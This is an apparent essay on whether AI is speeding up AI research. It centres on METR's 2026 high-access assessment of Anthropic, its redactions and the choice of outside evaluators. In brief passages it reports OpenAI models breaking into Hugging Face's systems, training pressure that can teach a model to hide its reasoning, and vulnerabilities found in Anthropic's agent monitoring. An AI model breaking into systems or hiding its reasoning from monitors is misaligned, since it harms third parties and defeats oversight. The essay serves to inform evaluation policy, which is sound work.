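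Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* in AI research directly, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per person. This gives a *σ* of 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and an explosion is possible. But frontier models were growing too, so each experiment near the frontier took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, *σ* came out at −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

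The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the ratio of research to training compute changed much over the decade, the figure of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

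Whether a speed-up feeds on itself depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run more of them every year. If researchers need experiments close to full size, better algorithms don't increase the number they can run, because companies use the compute they save to train more capable models and the experiments grow with them. Davidson replies to this objection that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strict view that experiments must be close to full size, but a weaker one against the milder view that small experiments work for a while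 and then stop being informative.

In 2025 Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, which he defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, with no extra hardware. A compute ceiling could prevent that and still allow a great deal of change. If it capped the speed-up at fivefold, software could make up to five years' progress in one.

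### Delays and short-lived spurts

In the simple model with *r* above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, software quality would become infinite after 55 months. Nobody expects this to happen, and Ord shows that a delay in the loop is enough to prevent it. Each improvement takes time to build, test and put to use, which Ord calls the generation time. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, software quality cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a bigger gain than the last.

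Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the 17-month scenario of Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months, so an improvement that required a new model would arrive too late to help with the next doubling. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model or making it cheaper to run, but nobody knows how much progress these methods can produce.

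Delay also limits how quickly a self-amplifying loop becomes visible. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to lead to better research, a small gain can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does. An evaluator who looks only for a sharp bend in a benchmark trend could miss the start of such a loop. An evaluator who studies a single company could also miss it, because an industry whose companies learn from one another can amplify its own progress even if no company could do so alone.

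People could also mistake a temporary speed-up for the beginning of an explosion, because the two would look the same at first. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of development that a program can score and then runs out of things to improve. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI cuts one's share to almost nothing. The total compute needed falls by nearly half, but further work on that process saves very little.

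### Whether evidence can decide in advance

Some people doubt that any evidence could distinguish a loop from a plateau before it is too late, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, a 2026 essay, takes this argument from a workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For example, people who expect fast progress can blame AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect a plateau can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

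The essay compares this with two episodes in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody could have known beforehand which explanation would succeed.

Both of Le Verrier's explanations could be tested, because each implied a planet that astronomers could look for. Someone who calls a bottleneck temporary can likewise name the date by which it should be gone, and someone who thinks AI has automated only the easy tasks can name the tasks it will still fail at on that date. Explanations without such a prediction deserve little weight from either side.

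Companies can also measure parts of the loop directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of AI labour as well. If teams with far more AI labour and the same compute made hardly any more progress, a loop driven by software alone would be very unlikely. If their progress rose almost in proportion to labour, the strict bottleneck view would be wrong. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be much cheaper, but the answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

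These measurements would change our estimate of the odds but not settle the question. An experiment at today's scale cannot rule out a bottleneck that appears only when labour has grown a thousandfold, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The essay is therefore right that conclusive evidence may come too late for governments to prepare. It also concedes that some indicators are better than others, and the quantities in the feedback loop are among the better ones if companies remeasure them with each generation of models.

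## A worked case: METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. The assessment was high-access, meaning the evaluators could see non-public data and documents and talk to staff. In its findings, published on November 5, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

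That acceleration claim has a stated baseline and a limited scope, and both are easy to lose in retelling. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP's wording omits the limit to well-specified tasks and moves the baseline to about when the speed-up began. Cotra gives the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, whereas METR used about nineteen months.

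### What METR could see

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". The access included metrics on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and on reinforcement learning. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

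METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's test results for those models, so any bias in Anthropic's testing would carry over into METR's estimate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

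METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

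### How METR measured the speed-up

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike the original, it includes models Anthropic has not released. To put those on the same timeline as released models, METR used the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. A simple way to write such a trend is

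score = a + b × t + c × u

where *t* is the number of years since the first model, and *u* is the number of years since October 2025, which is zero for earlier models. Scores rise by *b* points a year at first and by *b* + *c* points a year later, so the speed-up is (b + c) / b. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart uses a recent slope of about 29 points a year. METR's main analysis put the speed-up at 1.9 times, so the earlier slope would have been about 15 points a year. Anthropic would then have made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one.

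The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. This range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include, so METR's real uncertainty is wider.

The spacing of the points is a larger source of doubt, as it depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The further apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty, the more points the latest models' gains are worth and the larger the speed-up. METR tried other assumptions and got speed-ups by factors of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot rule out an increase of only 10%.

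The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their abilities and the wider comparison is misleading. The public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

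METR's judgment of "about twice" therefore depends on more than the index. Most of the team agreed with it, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. They also used evidence that readers cannot see. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could make public. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's surprise makes the result a little more credible, since the team was not looking to confirm a prediction.

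### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, which Bot Mutiny summarized as "perhaps about 80 percent." The number is a subjective judgment that METR called substantially uncertain.

METR reasoned partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. The cause can change in this way even if the rate of progress stays the same, because a one-off gain from another source fades as AI does more of the work.

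Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them said it was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

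Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelve from the best internal model in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra progress, then without AI Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old rate. AI therefore makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2). If AI were responsible for only half of the extra progress, the figure would be about 1.3 (2 / 1.5).

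| Speed-up over the earlier period | Share of the extra progress due to AI | Rate without AI | Speed-up caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

This is relevant to whether Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who thinks it has, compares today's progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI. METR's central estimates fall somewhat short of that, but a doubling is well within its range of uncertainty.

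### Bottlenecks and the coming year

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding is weaker than a forecast that progress will accelerate, because a bottleneck might not become obvious until research speeds up enough to reach it.

METR also found that AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this could soon change. So for now, the finding is mostly about AI that helps people do research, and it does not directly support a claim of full automation.

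### What readers can check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and some items were hard even to describe without giving them away. The missing material includes:

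- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving
- details of possible bottlenecks
- forecasts for future models
- METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, according to Cotra.

The published report also gives no separate figures for each stage of training. Such figures would show, for example, whether AI is speeding up pretraining or only the later stages, where a program can score more of the work.

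| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | A chart that includes unreleased models, to which anyone can fit other trends | Anthropic's tests of the unreleased models |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | The stated uncertainty and the other AECI estimates | The intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
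| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Whether this is consistent with rough outside estimates of compute | Anthropic's compute data |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | Some interview quotations and the Slack polls | The main reasons for the estimate |
| No obvious bottleneck stands in the way | General arguments about compute and research | Everything specific to Anthropic |

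So an outsider can test whether the index shows a speed-up, but can hardly test what caused it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have led to a better-informed debate but not settled it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This fits the approach that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out in October, in which evaluators see sensitive information about compute and training and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's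 judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to mid-July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before.

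In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public wording, "less than two". But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and the public version left readers with a firmer impression. METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

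The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It matters only because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Anthropic's data could not show whether it had passed that threshold, but "less than two" suggests that the company had measured a value safely below it. A range, or a stated probability of having passed two, would have avoided this impression without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

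METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger becomes serious.

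Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed the public version in August for how much it disclosed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had left out the extent of its own doubt, which no outsider could have noticed without reading both versions. Nothing METR published suggests that Anthropic hid a serious danger.

### Other explanations for the same data

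Some alternatives to METR's account concern what the faster rise in Anthropic's scores means, rather than whether it happened. The AECI is made of benchmarks, so it measures tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Choosing a research question is not that kind of task, and the failures of research taste in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to expect slower progress there. METR says it is uncertain how its estimate relates to broader real-world ability. It limits its claim to well-specified tasks, so this objection applies only to people who extend the claim to other kinds of work.

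Tuning to benchmarks is a more direct threat. If Anthropic began in late 2025 to train its models on material closer to the tests, their scores would climb faster than their abilities. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, but Anthropic could still be tuning them more than it used to. dprkay suggests that the index may also be biased towards straight lines, because people build new benchmarks in response to new models. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tests that can distinguish the newest models. Giving old and new models a set of tests that Anthropic had never seen would help to separate tuning from real improvement.

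A slow baseline would make the speed-up look larger than it is. METR listed this as a possible source of error, since Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 18 points a year instead of about 15, the same recent slope would give a speed-up of 1.6. The baseline also matters for Anthropic's threshold, which refers to the fastest extended progress the company has observed.

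#### A single jump

Perhaps Anthropic made one big leap with its Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, and otherwise kept improving at its old pace. A one-time jump and a steeper slope can be hard to tell apart after only a year. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year. After one year, a jump of 14 points with no change in slope would put them 29 points higher, and so would a slope of 29 points a year. After two years, the jump would put them 44 points higher and the steeper slope 58.

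The released models are consistent with a single jump. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading but calls it a valid claim about the public data. He says the unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The evidence against a jump therefore comes largely from models that nobody outside the company can test. There may also be fewer independent models than appear on the chart. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with released ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and takes them to be versions of the same underlying models.

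A mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration fits well. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. A better model might take a while to speed up progress, since researchers have to learn to use it and training takes time. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for this, the ratio was 1.69. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's main estimate, and part of the past year's gain will not recur.

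METR's finding on compute complicates the idea of a jump, because the obvious cause would be an unusually large training run. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used about as much compute as expected from the long-term trend, while some of the later Opus models used less. That could produce an apparent jump without faster growth in compute, but only someone with Anthropic's compute data can check this explanation.

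#### A delayed gain from reasoning models

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers the explanation that would most change the meaning of METR's result. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI coding agents, because they were not yet good enough.

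Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. They sped up in late 2025 by about the same amount, and this is visible on the public index without any internal data. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

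Epoch AI has evidence that reasoning models can have this effect. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models apparently drove. The same method could show whether a jump, a steeper slope or a mixture best predicts Anthropic's scores, if there were enough models to leave some out of the fitting and test the predictions on them.

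METR's account is compatible with part of this explanation, since METR accepts that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. METR may have good evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted it, along with the non-AI factor that one of its own researchers preferred. The redactions do the most damage here because an outsider cannot tell whether METR considered nostalgebraist's explanation and found evidence against it.

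The two accounts predict different trends. If the cause was a one-time gain from a training method, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line at the new rate. If AI is the main cause and keeps improving, the line should get steeper again, unless something else slows research down. dprkay suspects that this has already begun, with a speed-up of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about 2 times now, but adds that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise. The scores of Anthropic's next few models should help to decide between the two accounts, if the company keeps publishing results for models it doesn't release.

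## Choosing the evaluators and what they may see

Only Anthropic and METR have seen the evidence that could decide between METR's account of the speed-up and nostalgebraist's. Everyone else can wait for the next few models' scores or ask for another evaluator to see the evidence now. If they ask, they have to decide who it should be and what Anthropic may stop that evaluator from publishing.

### The candidates

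The table gives rough ratings of seven kinds of evaluator. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Power to obtain evidence | Ability to keep secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Highest | None | Already has everything | High | Can measure continuously |
| Non-profits such as METR | High, but few people | No company funding, but needs the company's cooperation | None | Good procedures, small security teams | Weeks to months |
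| Commercial auditors | Strong on procedures, weak on measuring AI research | The company usually hires and pays them | By contract, or where a law requires an audit | High | Often yearly |
| Government institutes (CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute) | High, if they can hire | No company funding, but ministers can set priorities | Mostly voluntary cooperation | High | Weeks to months |
| Academic panels | High in their own fields | Good, if members have no ties to the companies | None | Varies | Months |
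| Legislatures | Low without advisers | Don't depend on companies for access, but can be partisan | Strong in the US, weaker over foreign companies | Varies | Days for a letter, months for a legal fight |
| International scientific bodies | Broad | No single company or country controls them | None | Not set up for it | Often a year or more |

A good arrangement will usually combine more than one kind of evaluator. Most of the people best able to interpret the evidence have no power to demand it, and legislatures, which do have that power, would need help to understand it.

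Commercial auditing is one possible model, since companies already open their accounts to outside accountants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. But an auditor could find that a company had followed all of those rules without learning whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

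An accountant also has accounting rules to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra was writing about the danger of losing control of AI, which she says has no settled methods of measurement. Measuring acceleration has the same problem, since METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on its assumptions. Until experts agree on a method, an auditor's conclusions would rest mostly on the auditor's own judgment.

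Government institutes could combine technical skill with official backing. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. It also wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. More money would let CAISI hire more experts, but it wouldn't entitle them to see a company's training records. To improve access, IFP separately proposes that companies publish information about automated research and that Congress pass a transparency law. The UK AI Security Institute also depends largely on companies' cooperation. The European AI Office has legal power to request information about general-purpose models on the EU market, though this power may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

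Governments can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, 2026).

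Academic panels are better suited to judging methods than to tracking a company month by month. Kirgis and colleagues showed how much outsiders can learn from released models, but a panel would need a company's permission to do the same with an unreleased one. International bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, mainly assess published research, so they will also miss whatever a company redacts. They can still help governments agree on what the public evidence supports.

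### Who controls the assessment

An evaluator may be independent of a company in one respect but not in another, so it helps to ask who pays, who chooses the question, who approves interviews, who may redact, and who may publish a disagreement. METR has published enough about its own work to answer most of these questions.

METR is funded mainly by donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AI companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, which is worth money, but METR depends on them more for access to data that only they can supply.

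Outside evaluators have had varying control over the question they assess. In a 2025 review, METR commented on Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. In the 2026 acceleration assessment, METR made its own case using its own methods, but Anthropic dropped one of the planned checks midway. Proposals for future assessments may leave out acceleration. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators cover at least how companies monitor their AI agents, what security restrictions they place on them, and whether their models are aligned (behave as their developers intend). A government that wants evidence about recursive self-improvement would have to add that subject.

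Interviews let evaluators check a company's written answers. In 2025, METR asked for permission to question Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it finished its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Suppose one employee in ten knows something that contradicts the company's answers and would say so. An interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it. Fifteen interviews, about the number METR held in 2026, would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15). Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chances could be lower or higher.

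The right to redact has differed between assessments. The table compares the 2025 review with three later assessments: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); and the acceleration assessment.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could do before publication | What happened |
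|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | The private report, internal documents, written answers and one interview | Review the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Decide which non-public evidence METR could publish | METR said that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions |
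| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's private risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, documents and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the acceleration assessment but nothing from the misalignment review, over which it had the most power. This is probably because evidence about acceleration reveals how a company trains its models. But the published reviews may be a favourable selection, because if Anthropic had vetoed a critical review, the public might never have known it existed.

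Evidence can also be missing without any redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. Reviewing redactions alone would not reveal such omissions, so evaluators should ask for a list of all the evidence behind a conclusion, published or not.

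METR (2026) showed that it can disagree with Anthropic in public in its reviews of the February and August risk reports. But published disagreements can understate the original ones. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, and because METR disclosed both counts, readers could still see that the first draft was weaker.

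### METR's terms since October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Another source told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property.

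METR set out its current approach on October 14, including the right to disclose redactions, a right it used in the acceleration assessment. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, with company computers and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

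These terms are clearly better than a veto, because readers at least learn that evidence is missing and whether it matters. But they don't ensure that outsiders can check the conclusion. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right, which would stop a company from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The 2025 review included a useful test, in which METR had to state what sort of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. If a company and an evaluator still disagreed about a redaction, a neutral person would have to decide.

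The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, and METR takes precautions. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill, and two months later someone probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information got out, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

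Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because fewer colleagues can check the work. Reuters reported that the negotiators discussed two other precautions: having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff may be less frank with evaluators if a colleague is listening. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to apply the same method at both. Using the same method might show why METR's estimate of the speed-up fell when it included other developers' models.

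### The case against METR, and its answer

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR for its candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. For example, auditing rules generally treat it as a conflict of interest if an auditor has lived with or dated someone under audit.

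METR's policy on money and conflicts is, in effect, its reply. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can, as it did for the team member with the Anthropic job offer, and discloses the rest in its reports. This works reasonably well for money and job offers, but disclosing a friendship doesn't stop it from influencing a judgment, and METR asked readers to trust its judgment when it credited AI with most of the speed-up.

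Such ties could bias a claim about self-improvement, but the direction isn't obvious. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic could be reluctant to embarrass the company, but may also share its expectation that AI will soon transform research. METR was surprised by its own result, which is some evidence that a shared expectation did not produce it.

The complaint about staffing is easier to quantify. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 0.53 person-years. Repeating the assessment every quarter at five companies would take about eleven full-time people (0.53 × 4 × 5), and METR's website lists only about 25 technical staff, who have other work. Having too few people can also make the results worse. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They had to leave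 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but in the US those supervisors have a legal right to be there, as do inspectors in nuclear plants and meat factories. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot make Anthropic hand over a document or change its plans. It can publish its disagreement and refuse to endorse a claim, which may embarrass a company that has promised independent scrutiny.

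METR made a more serious admission when it released its 2025 review. It said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". For example, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on Claude's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's persistent questions exposed an honest mistake, but a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer. METR also said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

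By 2026, METR could see far more data and interview more people, but a company willing to falsify its test scores for unreleased models might still have misled it.

### How thorough an audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels because "independently assessed" can describe either reading one report or spending months inside a company. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

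METR says its 2025 review would fall well short of the highest level. A permanent team inside the company is a step towards that level, but the team would also need to collect data directly, so that the company could not choose or alter what the team saw. Anyone who cites an audit as evidence of self-improvement should therefore say how long it lasted, what data the auditors collected themselves and what data they accepted from the company.

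Charnock and colleagues describe a possible permanent arrangement. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to tell them why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would publish a plan for acting on the recommendations and name a senior employee to be accountable for its response. If a serious problem remained, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

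Experience so far is much more limited. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. At OpenAI that summer, the evaluators could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. These pilots show that companies can admit outsiders and benefit from it, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work against a company that wanted to conceal something.

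### The UK committee's request

British MPs asked to see what Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons, sent a letter to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, asking for either the full report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

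White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline. The letter gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White called METR's conclusions serious and said Anthropic broadly agreed with them. White also accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off the company continues to assess.

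Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday, December 11.

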